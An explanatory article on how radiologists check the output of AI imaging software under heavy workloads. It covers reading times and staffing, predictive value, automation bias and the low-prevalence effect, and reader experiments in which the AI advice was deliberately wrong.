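# How radiologists check AI diagnostic findings under time pressure, and what happens when they cannot

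## What a radiologist has to check, and how much time there is

A radiologist is a doctor who interprets images of the inside of the body to diagnose disease, and writes a report for the doctor who requested the scan. The main imaging techniques are plain X-ray, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT), which uses X-rays to build cross-sections of the body, and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which builds them with magnetic fields and radio waves. Over the past decade, hospitals have added machine-learning software that searches the same images for signs of disease. The radiologist still signs the report and is responsible for it, so they now also have to decide in each case whether the software's output is right.

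### From the scan to the signed report

For a chest CT, for example, a radiographer runs the scanner, which often produces several hundred thin image slices and sends them to the hospital's image archive. The scan then joins a worklist, the queue of scans waiting to be read. A radiologist opens the scan, reads the referring doctor's question, scrolls through the slices, compares them with the patient's earlier scans, and dictates or types a report. When the radiologist signs the report, it is released to the referring doctor, who acts on it.

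AI can be used at several points along this path. Before anyone opens the scan, triage software can check it for an emergency, such as a clot in the arteries of the lung, and move it up the worklist if it finds one. During the reading, software can outline a suspicious region or attach a score, say 87 out of 100, for how likely disease is. At the end, a language model can draft a report for the radiologist to edit and sign.

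These outputs differ in what the radiologist has to check. Unlike an outline, a score for the whole scan doesn't show the radiologist where to look. A change in the queue is hard to check because a scan that the software wrongly ranked low just reaches the radiologist later. Every sentence in a draft report is a claim to check, including those that call an organ normal.

Accounts differ on how far automated report drafting has come. Knowable Magazine lists it among the things current tools do. In early 2026, an engineering professor interviewed by CNN's Eadicicco for *This job has become the ultimate case study* thought software that fills in reports automatically was probably still far off.

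The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. RT Medical's *Radiology Maintains Dominant Position in Medical AI* reports that the list held 1,451 devices at the end of 2025, 1,104 of them for radiology. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) reports 1,614 devices in the update of 4 September 2026, with the same 76% share for radiology, or about 1,230 devices. Both companies sell to this market, but Eadicicco reported a similar share, 1,041 of 1,357. The list is also slightly out of date, because the FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* adds some devices only in a later update, once their decision summaries are public.

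Authorisation does not mean that hospitals use a product, and software that only sharpens images gives a radiologist no finding to agree or disagree with. Nearly all the products that do comment on disease are aids. Eadicicco found that physicians still make the diagnoses and write the reports.

### How often the output is right

A yes-or-no reading can miss a disease or report one that isn't there, so measuring accuracy takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom a reader or system identifies. If 10 patients have lung cancer and the software flags 9 of them, its sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom a reader or system clears. If 990 patients don't have lung cancer and the software leaves 891 of them unflagged, its specificity is also 90%.

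To judge how far to believe a flag on a scan, a radiologist needs the positive predictive value, the share of positive calls that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine this value, because it also depends heavily on prevalence, the share of examined patients who have the disease. The table shows results for the same imaginary software, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, when used on 1,000 people in a screening programme and on 1,000 patients in a specialist clinic.

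| | Screening, prevalence 1% | Clinic, prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 9 | 180 |
| False alarms | 99 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 8% | 69% |
| Diseased patients among the unflagged | 1 in 892 | 20 in 740 (1 in 37) |

In the screening programme, eleven of every twelve flags are wrong, although the software is the same. Knowable Magazine explains that most diseases are uncommon, so far more healthy people than sick ones are tested, which creates more chances for a false alarm. The bottom row shows that a radiologist who searches every unflagged screening scan will go through nearly nine hundred for each cancer the software missed.

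Radiologists also make errors, at an estimated rate of 3 to 5% in diagnostic imaging, according to Knowable Magazine. The magazine quotes the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz on a hypothetical tool that finds 95% of lung nodules (small round spots), compared with 90% for radiologists. Langlotz says the radiologist will still catch some of the nodules the tool misses, because people and software fail on different cases. Out of 1,000 nodules, the tool would miss 50. If its misses were unrelated to the radiologist's, the radiologist would find 45 of those 50. The real number is surely lower, since faint nodules are hard for everyone to find. To find any of them, the radiologist has to search as carefully as if the tool were not there.

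Automation bias threatens that search. It is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion, or to stop looking because the machine has marked nothing, when one's own reading would have been right. For example, a radiologist who would have called a shadow an old scar might report a possible tumour because the software outlined it. Another might skim a brain scan because no warning appeared, and overlook a small bleed. Some writers call the second error automation complacency, but automation bias covers both.

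The strength of the bias may depend on when the radiologist sees the AI output. In concurrent reading, the output is visible from the start, so the radiologist opens a mammogram with the outlines already on it. In a second look, the output appears only after the radiologist has formed or recorded a reading. For example, they note "no abnormality", then switch the outlines on and reconsider.

### What a check has to settle

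If the software outlines a nodule in the right lung, the radiologist first has to decide whether it is real. A blood vessel seen end-on can look like a nodule on one slice, but scrolling up and down shows that it is a tube. Movement during the scan can also produce false shapes. It helps to know where a particular tool tends to fail. Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, gave Knowable Magazine the example of a tool whose 95% overall accuracy hides a 30% error rate on scans in which the patient moved. Few doctors are likely to know such details about the tools they use. In a 2026 American Medical Association survey that the magazine cites, more than a quarter of physicians had received no training about AI and only 11% had received a lot.

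The software seldom shows how it reached a result, which makes this harder. Doctors have long overruled computers, and by Langlotz's account they override about half of the drug-interaction warnings in electronic records. But a drug warning follows a rule that the doctor knows and can apply to the patient. A neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) typically gives only a result, so a radiologist who sees nothing inside the outline cannot easily tell whether it marks a false alarm or a finding too subtle to see.

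Even if a nodule is real, it may not matter for the patient. A small nodule is more worrying in someone being treated for bowel cancer than in a healthy thirty-year-old, so the radiologist needs the referral letter and medical record, which the image software may not have received. The radiologist also has to check whether the nodule is new or has grown by opening an earlier scan, finding the same place in the lung and comparing sizes. A nodule that has not changed for years is much less worrying than one that has recently doubled in size.

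The radiologist also has to look for findings the software did not mark. The software may have missed a second nodule of the kind it searches for, or the patient may have a problem it is not designed to detect. A lung-nodule tool, for example, will not report a fractured rib or a liver mass at the bottom edge of the scan. Checking outlined nodules takes more work the more there are, but the radiologist knows where to look. Ruling out unmarked findings requires searching the whole image, as the radiologist would have done without the software. A complete check therefore takes about as long as an ordinary reading, plus the time spent on the marks, unless the software also speeds up part of the search. If using AI saves a lot of time, the radiologist may no longer be searching the whole image.

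### The time available

National statistics cover the number of scans much better than the time spent reading them. NHS England's *Diagnostic Imaging Dataset Statistical Release* (2026) reports 50.8 million imaging tests in England in the year to March 2026. There were 4.12 million in March alone, including 1.88 million X-rays, 0.97 million ultrasound examinations, 0.71 million CT scans and 0.41 million MRI scans.

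How long each takes to read is less clear. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, a survey that every UK radiology department answered, says only that a complex CT may take far longer to report than a plain X-ray. Hospital records give a rough upper limit for the typical reading time. *Subspecialized radiological reporting reduces radiology report turnaround time* found that, in the hospitals it covered, the median time to a first signature in late 2018 was 20 minutes for X-rays, 41 for CT and 55 for MRI. Those times include waiting in the queue, so the typical reading was shorter. Only experiments that time readers at the screen can show how much shorter.

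According to the census, consultants (senior specialists) spend an estimated 48% of their time reading and reporting on images, or about 20 hours a week on a full-time contract of 42 hours. Trainees are present for about a third of that reporting time. Consultants spend another 16% of their time in meetings with other specialists to discuss patients, and 10% advising referring doctors and vetting their requests.

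Radiologists have a growing amount of work to fit into those hours, and the scans that take longest to report are increasing fastest. CT, MRI and nuclear medicine, which radiologists report almost entirely themselves, rose from 22% of all scans in 2019 to 28%. In England the number of these complex scans grew by 9% in the latest year, while the UK's consultant workforce grew by 4.3%. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the national shortfall at 32%, or 2,313 full-time posts. The growth rates are firmer evidence that staffing isn't keeping up, because the college campaigns for more radiologists and bases the shortfall on its own calculation of need.

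Clinical directors estimate that a hospital's own staff report only 62% of CT scans and 66% of MRI scans within contracted hours. Departments cover the rest with overtime and outside companies. Outsourcing has its own checking problem, which predates AI. Ninety percent of clinical directors worry about the extra work outsourcing creates, such as double-checking the reports that come back.

Some scans still miss England's target of a report within four weeks. In 2024, 976,000 did, about 2% of the total, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Radiology delays worst on record despite spend on private providers soaring* (2025). The census puts the figure for the financial year 2024/25 at over a million.

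### The turnaround figures that companies quote

AI companies often cite a US statistic to make their case. When Aidoc (2026), which sells radiology AI, announced a consortium with twelve US health systems in August 2026, it said that the time to interpret outpatient scans "more than doubled between 2014 and 2023". It credited the figure to the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, which studies the economics of radiology.

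The figure is accurate, but it measures something narrower than it suggests. Eric Christensen and colleagues at the institute took a 5% sample of patients in traditional Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for older people. They matched the bill for each scan with the bill for its interpretation and counted the calendar days between them. According to the abstract, reprinted in InsuranceNewsNet's *New Findings in Managed Care* (2026), the mean across 2,578,953 scans rose from 0.091 days in 2014 to 0.193 in 2023, an increase of 113%. The rise was 318% for CT and 63% for X-rays.

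Hall (2026) reported in *Turnaround Times for Radiology Reports* that most scans were read on the same calendar day throughout the study period, though the share read a day or more later rose 2.5-fold. Even in 2023, the mean of 0.193 days implies that at most about 19 scans in 100 waited past midnight. Radiology Business' *Imaging interpretation turnaround times more than double over a decade* converted the means into hours, giving a rise from 2 hours 11 minutes to 4 hours 37 minutes. These figures are converted from counts of calendar days, because the bills don't include times of day. A scan done at 8 a.m. and read at 11 p.m. counts as zero days, while a scan done shortly before midnight and read half an hour later counts as one.

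An update extended the series to 2024. Turnaround times rose 27% that year, after rising 60% in 2023, for a total increase of 177% since 2014, according to the institute's statement in Imaging Technology News (2026). The 2024 increase made up 33.4% of the ten-year rise, a figure that some reports, including AuntMinnie's *Imaging turnaround times continued to climb in 2024*, mistakenly give as the increase for 2024 alone.

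Christensen's team concluded that the workforce has reached maximum capacity. The sudden climb after 2021 and the British staffing figures fit that explanation, but billing data cannot establish a cause, and a shift towards evening scanning would also push the measure up. Turnaround is also a poor measure of checking because it consists largely of waiting. It falls when radiologists read more efficiently but also when they look less carefully, so a hospital that reports faster turnaround after installing AI has not shown that its radiologists still search the whole image.

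The Royal College of Radiologists found that three-quarters of British radiology departments now use AI, and over half use it to help interpret images. Of the departments that use it for interpretation, nearly three-quarters report no effect on workload. These reports are clinical directors' impressions, not timed measurements. The lack of effect would be expected if radiologists still read every scan in full, but early or poorly connected software could also explain it.

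## What theory predicts about checking a system that is usually right

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, looked at this problem long before hospitals bought AI. Many of their early experiments concerned pilots, who have to notice the rare failures of automatic cockpit systems.

### Why attention drifts from a reliable system

Watching for rare events is hard even without automation. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get worse at noticing infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they watch, and several studies found that nobody sustains efficient attention for hours. A very reliable machine makes this harder because its operators tend to underestimate how likely it is to fail.

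These findings don't transfer directly to radiology. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A radiologist can still miss a tumour by ending the search too early, but not by glancing away for a moment.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, ran the first experiment to show that automation itself can worsen monitoring. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels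 every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability caught substantially fewer of the malfunctions the routine missed than the people whose routine switched.

The same researchers found that people with nothing to do except monitor detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), likewise finds complacency when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. A hospital radiologist who takes phone calls and dictates while reading is in that situation. A screening reader working through mammograms in a quiet room is closer to the monitoring-only condition, so the cockpit result gives less reason to expect complacency there. The screening reader could still become complacent, since clinical studies summarised by Roy, Rashid and Mia in *Source-Dependent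 Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found automation bias in people with only one task as well.

Cockpit research suggests one remedy. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that occasionally handing control back to the operator can prevent the decline, and reproduces the effect in a computer model. The equivalent in radiology would be to hide the AI output on some scans.

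### Ten thousand mammograms

The numbers in this example are invented but plausible. A screening programme takes 10,000 mammograms, and 60 of the women have breast cancer. The AI has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 54 of the cancers and misses 6. It also flags 497 (5%) of the 9,940 women without breast cancer. A radiologist needs 25 seconds to read a mammogram and another 10 to examine a flag.

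| | Flagged scans | Unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 551 | 9,449 |
| Cancers among them | 54 | 6 |
| Share with cancer | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,575 |
| Time for the check | 1.5 hours | 66 hours |
| Time per cancer present | 1 min 42 s | 11 hours |

The comparison slightly understates the time that flagged scans take, because it leaves out the ordinary reading that the radiologist also has to do. With that reading included, the flagged scans take 5.4 hours, or 6 minutes per cancer. The unflagged scans still take more than a hundred times as long for each cancer they contain.

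### Acting on a flag and relying on silence

Each pile can lead to one of the two errors that make up automation bias. Recalling a healthy woman for further tests because of a false flag is a commission error, and overlooking a cancer because the AI did not flag it is an omission error. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues attribute these errors to different machine failures, the first to incorrect advice and the second to missing advice.

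Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished compliance, the tendency to act when a warning appears, from reliance, the tendency not to act when there is none. In his analysis, compliance should depend on how often warnings are right, and reliance on how often the system is right when it gives no warning. In the example, only 9.8% of flags are right, but the system is right in 99.94% of the cases it doesn't flag. A radiologist who adjusted perfectly to those figures would treat every flag with suspicion and trust the absence of a flag almost completely.

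People only partly behave this way. In experiments, false alarms have made people less willing to act on warnings, but also less willing to trust the absence of a warning, so the two tendencies are not fully independent. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students doing a visual detection task kept responding to a warning light that carried no information. They found it hardest to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging, as an outline on a mammogram is.

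People can also rely too little on an aid. Participants in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* had an accurate aid that also displayed a confidence level, but they used it much less effectively than pairs of people use each other's judgements. Some radiologists will therefore dismiss correct flags, especially after hundreds of false ones.

For patients with cancer, wrongly trusting the AI when it flags nothing is the more dangerous error. It may also be the more common one, since automation bias is reportedly strongest when the AI advises that a case is normal (*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*).

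### Why readers miss rare cancers

Checking the cases the AI did not flag is difficult even for someone who distrusts it, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

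Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes a model in which people who rarely find a target give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report one. Eye tracking supports the idea that they give up sooner, since searchers make fewer eye movements and more often never look at the target when targets are rare. The demand for stronger evidence fits the finding that false alarms usually fall along with detections. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, still gives the same account.

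Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, objected that many of the misses were hasty key presses that people correct if given the chance. Kunar answers that later experiments removed such slips and people still missed more of the rare targets.

The best evidence that this happens to radiologists comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. Over nine months they inserted 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the daily work of 14 breast radiologists at a Boston hospital. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours and missed an average of 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found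 by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, but people who know they are being tested may also try harder. The false-positive rate was higher in the laboratory (27%) than in the clinic (20%), as the theory predicts, but the difference was not statistically significant.

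AI sorts the scans into two groups with different cancer prevalence. In the example, 0.6% of women have cancer, compared with about 10% of those flagged and 0.06% of the rest. If the prevalence effect carries over to these groups, a flag should make a radiologist search longer and accept weaker evidence of cancer, while the absence of a flag should make them search for less time and require stronger evidence.

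The size of the effect of the AI's silence is uncertain, because screening prevalence is already low. Evans and colleagues raised prevalence in the clinic from 0.3% to 1% and assumed the change was too small to affect how people searched. If so, a fall from 0.6% to 0.06% might not matter much either. Some evidence suggests that it would. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by players of an airport-security game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, the players were not radiologists, and they were looking for 78 kinds of item at once, so they may have neglected the rarest in favour of the others, whereas a radiologist reading an unflagged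 mammogram has no common target to favour.

### Why people skip the harder check

Searching a whole unflagged scan takes more effort than examining a flagged area, and nearly always finds nothing. In the clinical studies that Roy and colleagues summarise, automation bias grew as verifying the machine's output became more complex.

Even a very small effort can put people off. In one condition of Kunar's experiments, students searching mammograms for pasted-in tumours could choose whether to see the computer's marks after looking at the image. They chose to see them on only 34% of trials. The students were declining the computer's help rather than skipping a check on it, but busy radiologists may treat any optional step the same way.

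Experience also does little to correct the habit of skimming. If a radiologist skims 1,000 unflagged scans in the example, there is a slightly better than even chance that none of them contains a cancer. If one does, it may be discovered only months or years later, perhaps at another hospital. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people’s decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, refer to operators' "apparent over-reliance", and "apparent" is a fair qualification here because each decision to skim is a reasonable bet, with odds of 1,575 to 1 against cancer. The harm shows only across thousands of scans, where radiologists are almost certain to encounter the six cancers.

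### When a biased reader still finds more cancers

Automation bias doesn't by itself make AI harmful, because the flags also help. A short formula combines the two effects:

aided sensitivity = *a*·*x* + *b*·(1 − *x*)

Here *x* is the AI's sensitivity, *a* is the share of cancers flagged by the AI that the reader finds, and *b* is the share of cancers missed by the AI that the reader finds. Suppose *a* is 0.95 and *b* is 0.40 with the AI on. With it off, the same reader's shares for those two groups of cancers would be 0.80 and 0.70. These rates are also illustrative.

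| | Cancers | Found unaided | Found aided | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the cancer | 54 | 43.2 | 51.3 | +8.1 |
| AI misses the cancer | 6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | −1.8 |
| Total | 60 | 47.4 | 53.7 | +6.3 |

The reader is heavily biased and misses almost half the cancers they would otherwise have found in the second group, but still does better overall because that group is small. This helps explain how the same software could produce two sets of results that seem to conflict. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, finds that randomised trials of AI in detection tasks show gains, while smaller or less rigorous studies show readers doing much worse when the AI is wrong.

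The benefit depends on the AI's sensitivity. The reader's chance of finding a cancer rises by 0.15 if the AI flags it and falls by 0.30 if the AI misses it. If *x* is the AI's sensitivity, the gains and losses cancel out when 0.15·*x* = 0.30·(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67%. At a sensitivity of 60%, the aided reader would find 43.8 cancers and the unaided reader 45.6.

This calculation makes several assumptions, above all that *a* and *b* stay fixed when *x* changes. The unaided rates can't stay fixed either, because an unaided reader finds 47.4 cancers among the same 60 women whichever software is installed. A worse AI misses more of the easy cancers, so the unaided reader's rate among its misses must rise. If the unaided total stays at 47.4 and *a* and *b* don't change, the break-even point rises to about 71%.

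The research on complacency also suggests that *b* falls as the AI improves and readers come to trust it. At 90% sensitivity, even a reader who never opened an unflagged scan would find 51.3 cancers, more than without AI. But if the AI's sensitivity then fell to 70% without anyone noticing, for instance after a hospital replaced its scanners, the same reader would find only 39.9. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* suggests that readers may be slow to adapt, as people can keep depending on an aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it.

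The result also depends on the reader. Without help, an expert might find 0.92 of the first group and 0.80 of the second. If the AI brings this reader to the same 0.95 and 0.40, the total falls slightly, from 54.5 cancers to 53.7. According to Roy and colleagues, Povyakalo and colleagues found a similar pattern with older software, which raised sensitivity by 0.016 among the weakest readers and lowered it by 0.145 among the six best.

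Readers and the AI may also tend to miss the same cancers. Suppose the unaided reader would find only 30% of the cancers the AI misses, but still 47.4 cancers in total. If bias reduces that 30% in the same proportion as before, to about 17%, it causes the reader to miss 0.8 more cancers instead of 1.8. But the AI also helps less, because the reader would have found more of the cancers it flags anyway, and the net gain drops from 6.3 cancers to 4.9. If the reader could never find any of the cancers the AI misses, bias would cause no additional misses, and the reader would find no cancers in the 66 hours spent on unflagged scans.

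The formula also leaves out healthy women. A reader who accepts flags more readily will raise *a* but also recall more women without the disease. For every additional 10% of the false flags the reader accepts, about 50 healthy women have further tests.

### Where the time saving has to come from

Reading every scan in full protects *b*, but in the example it takes 69.4 hours, and examining the flags brings the total to 71. The AI may then help the radiologist find more cancers, but it adds about 2% to the work.

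To save time, the radiologist has to spend less of it on the unflagged scans, which make up 94% of the total. Spending 10 seconds on each instead of 25 would save 39 hours. The theory predicts that *b* would then fall, and each drop of 0.1 means 0.6 more missed cancers per 10,000 women. Not reading the unflagged scans at all would save 66 hours but miss the 2.4 cancers that even the biased reader finds in them. Whether either option is acceptable depends on what the radiologists would do with the time saved.

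Screening programmes that use double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram independently, could also replace one of the two with AI. European guidelines recommend double reading, according to Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Double reading 10,000 mammograms takes about 139 hours. With AI, the remaining radiologist could read every scan in full and examine the flags in 71 hours. This would save nearly half the work without anyone reading faster, but the programme would miss the cancers that only the second radiologist would have found, unless the AI found them. Screening trials have tested versions of this arrangement.

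## Experiments in which the AI was deliberately wrong

The harm from automation bias depends largely on how many of the AI's misses the reader still catches, and hospitals can't measure that quickly. In the invented screening programme above, the AI misses six cancers in 10,000 mammograms, so a study would need about 167,000 mammograms to collect 100 missed cancers. Investigators avoid the wait by taking scans whose correct reading they already know, attaching wrong advice to some of them, and counting how often readers follow it.

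The simplest experiments compare readers' accuracy when the AI's advice is wrong with their accuracy when it is right. The difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. To isolate the harm, investigators also need to know how accurate the same readers are without advice. They can have the readers read the same scans twice, weeks apart, with advice only once, or record an answer before the advice appears.

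### The Cologne mammography study

Later work usually builds on a 2023 experiment led from University Hospital Cologne. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what looked like an AI system. The investigators simulated the AI, so they controlled which suggestions were wrong.

Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale breast radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer. Categories 1 and 2 mean no sign of cancer, 3 means probably harmless but worth an early repeat scan, and 4 and 5 mean suspicious enough for a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

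The table shows how often each group chose the correct category. The group sizes come from the Radiological Society of North America's 2023 press release, *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, and the information on mammography experience comes from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

| Group | Readers | Average mammography experience | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
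|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 10.8 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, inexperienced readers correctly graded two or three of the 12 mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, and very experienced readers correctly graded five or six. When the suggestions were right, the three experience groups scored almost the same.

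The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow an AI suggestion that was too high, which would lead to unnecessary biopsies in a clinic. On the study's measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The inexperienced readers also rated the AI's accuracy at 9 out of 10 and their own grading at 2 out of 10.

The investigators acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI, so the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers does not measure harm. Whether the AI helps or harms these readers overall depends on how accurate they would have been alone. If they would have graded 65% of the mammograms correctly, right advice raised their accuracy by about 15 points and wrong advice lowered it by 45. An AI that was wrong in 10% of cases would then raise their overall accuracy by about 9 points.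 If they would have graded 75% correctly, the gain from right advice was only 5 points and the loss from wrong advice was 55, and the same AI would slightly lower their overall accuracy.

The readers sometimes overruled the AI. Accepting all 40 suggestions, of which 28 were right and 12 wrong, would have given a score of 70%. Weighting the table's figures in the same proportion gives about 62% for the inexperienced group, 64% for the moderately experienced and 71% for the very experienced. The two less experienced groups would have done better by accepting everything, because they overruled about a fifth of the correct suggestions.

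This fits an experiment from the same year by the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Salz with the computer scientist Rajpurkar. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), they gave professional radiologists AI predictions in the form of probabilities, and the radiologists' performance did not improve on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and neglected the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. A radiologist can trust wrong advice too much and right advice too little in the same session, because it is difficult to tell which advice is right.

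### When the advice comes from a colleague

Part of the Cologne result may not depend on the advice coming from an AI. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short patient history, a list of findings and a proposed diagnosis. Human experts had written all the advice, and two of the eight diagnoses each participant saw were wrong. Some participants read that the advice came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and the rest read that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr S. Johnson.

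Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as AI advice, but the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. In a follow-up with only correct advice, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated AI-labelled advice more highly than human advice. Doctors' opinions of AI are evidently a poor predictor of whether they will follow its advice.

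The experiment had no control group that worked without advice. Participants who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit for a correct answer whatever they proposed instead, so their true accuracy under wrong advice may have been lower.

Gaube and colleagues also report wide variation between individuals, but each radiologist saw only two wrong diagnoses, too few to tell a susceptible radiologist from an unlucky one. About 28% of radiologists rejected both, and another 28% accepted both. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting each one, 25% would reject both and 25% would accept both. A hospital that wanted to identify staff who need extra training would need a much longer test.

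The gap was larger in a later chest X-ray experiment. RSNA reports that physicians were 85 to 93% accurate when the AI's advice was correct and 24 to 26% accurate when it was wrong, depending on the kind of explanation the AI gave.

### A correct grade with the wrong treatment plan

The Cologne study scored only the BI-RADS grade, but what happens to the patient depends on the plan that follows. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) measured both the grade and the plan in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*.

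One experiment used 15 fictional, text-only breast cases that ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote and two radiologists checked and corrected. Twenty residents (radiologists in training) read descriptions of the imaging findings, followed by the AI's estimated risk of cancer and an interpretation of it. Every case had two versions, one with a reasonable estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case, and half of the 300 assessments involved a wrong estimate.

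Wrong estimates reduced the share of correct management plans from 84.0% to 67.3%. The share of correct grades fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, and that difference could be due to chance. Residents graded 93 cases correctly despite a wrong estimate, but in 19.4% of those cases they still changed the management plan to fit the estimate.

For example, a resident might read about an irregular mass, correctly grade it as suspicious, and then recommend a repeat scan in six months instead of a biopsy because the AI put the risk at 20%. If the mass is cancer, it has six more months to grow. A study that scored only the grade would count this case as a success.

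The 19.4% figure needs some caution because residents saw each case only once and had no earlier plan to revise, so "changed" is an inference. The study gives no matching figure for cases with right estimates, and some of these 18 mismatches might have occurred anyway. It also reports that the opposite mismatch, a wrong grade with a correct plan, occurred in only 4.3% of assessments, but its own totals contradict this. Residents chose 101 correct plans under wrong advice, and at most 75 of those can belong to correctly graded cases, which leaves at least 26 with a wrong grade. Mismatches therefore occurred in both directions, which still supports measuring plans directly. The fall in correct plans is a firmer result than the 19.4% figure.

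Nearly all of that fall came from the ten residents in their first three years. Their share of correct plans dropped from 77.3% to 45.3%, and in the cancer cases from 92% to 48%. Among the ten senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast radiology, the overall share went from 90.7% to 89.3%.

### Real errors in MRI and CT

Investigators can also select cases in which real software made a mistake. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used 20 MRI scans from a practice that uses commercial software to look for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. In ten of the scans, the software had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel. Nine readers assessed every scan with and without the marks, at least four weeks apart, so each reader's unaided assessment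 served as the comparison.

The three least experienced readers, all residents with at most a year of neuroradiology, rated the falsely marked spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. They recommended a follow-up MRI 9 times without the marks and 21 times with them. Three board-certified radiologists gave the certainly normal rating 18 times without the marks and 14 times with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The three specialists in neuroradiology gave it 19 times in both conditions.

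The software also raised the residents' sensitivity from 69% to 100%. For all nine readers together, sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, while specificity stayed at 79%. But Kim and colleagues had chosen the scans for their false alarms, so the experiment provides little evidence of how readers behave when the software misses an aneurysm. Many of the readers were not worried about missed aneurysms, because they assumed that a commercial product must be tuned to miss very little. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so some of what looks like misplaced trust may be self-protection.

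*Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, a study with no planted or specially selected errors, found that AI had no effect on accuracy on average. Six readers assessed 100 consecutive patients with and without a commercial AI system. Their overall accuracy was 0.87 with AI and 0.86 without, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Residents changed 19 scores after seeing the AI output, compared with 9 for general radiologists and 7 for experts. Gains from right advice may still have hidden losses from wrong advice, as they did in the earlier screening example.

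The most reassuring result comes from emergency CT scans of the head. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a prospective study at several hospitals, the AI missed 45 cases of bleeding inside the skull, and radiologists working with it found all 45. The AI detected all 12 bleeds that the radiologists missed. It also raised false alarms in 12.65% of patients without a bleed, but the radiologists wrongly reported a bleed in only 0.17% of these patients, so they must have dismissed nearly all of the false alarms.

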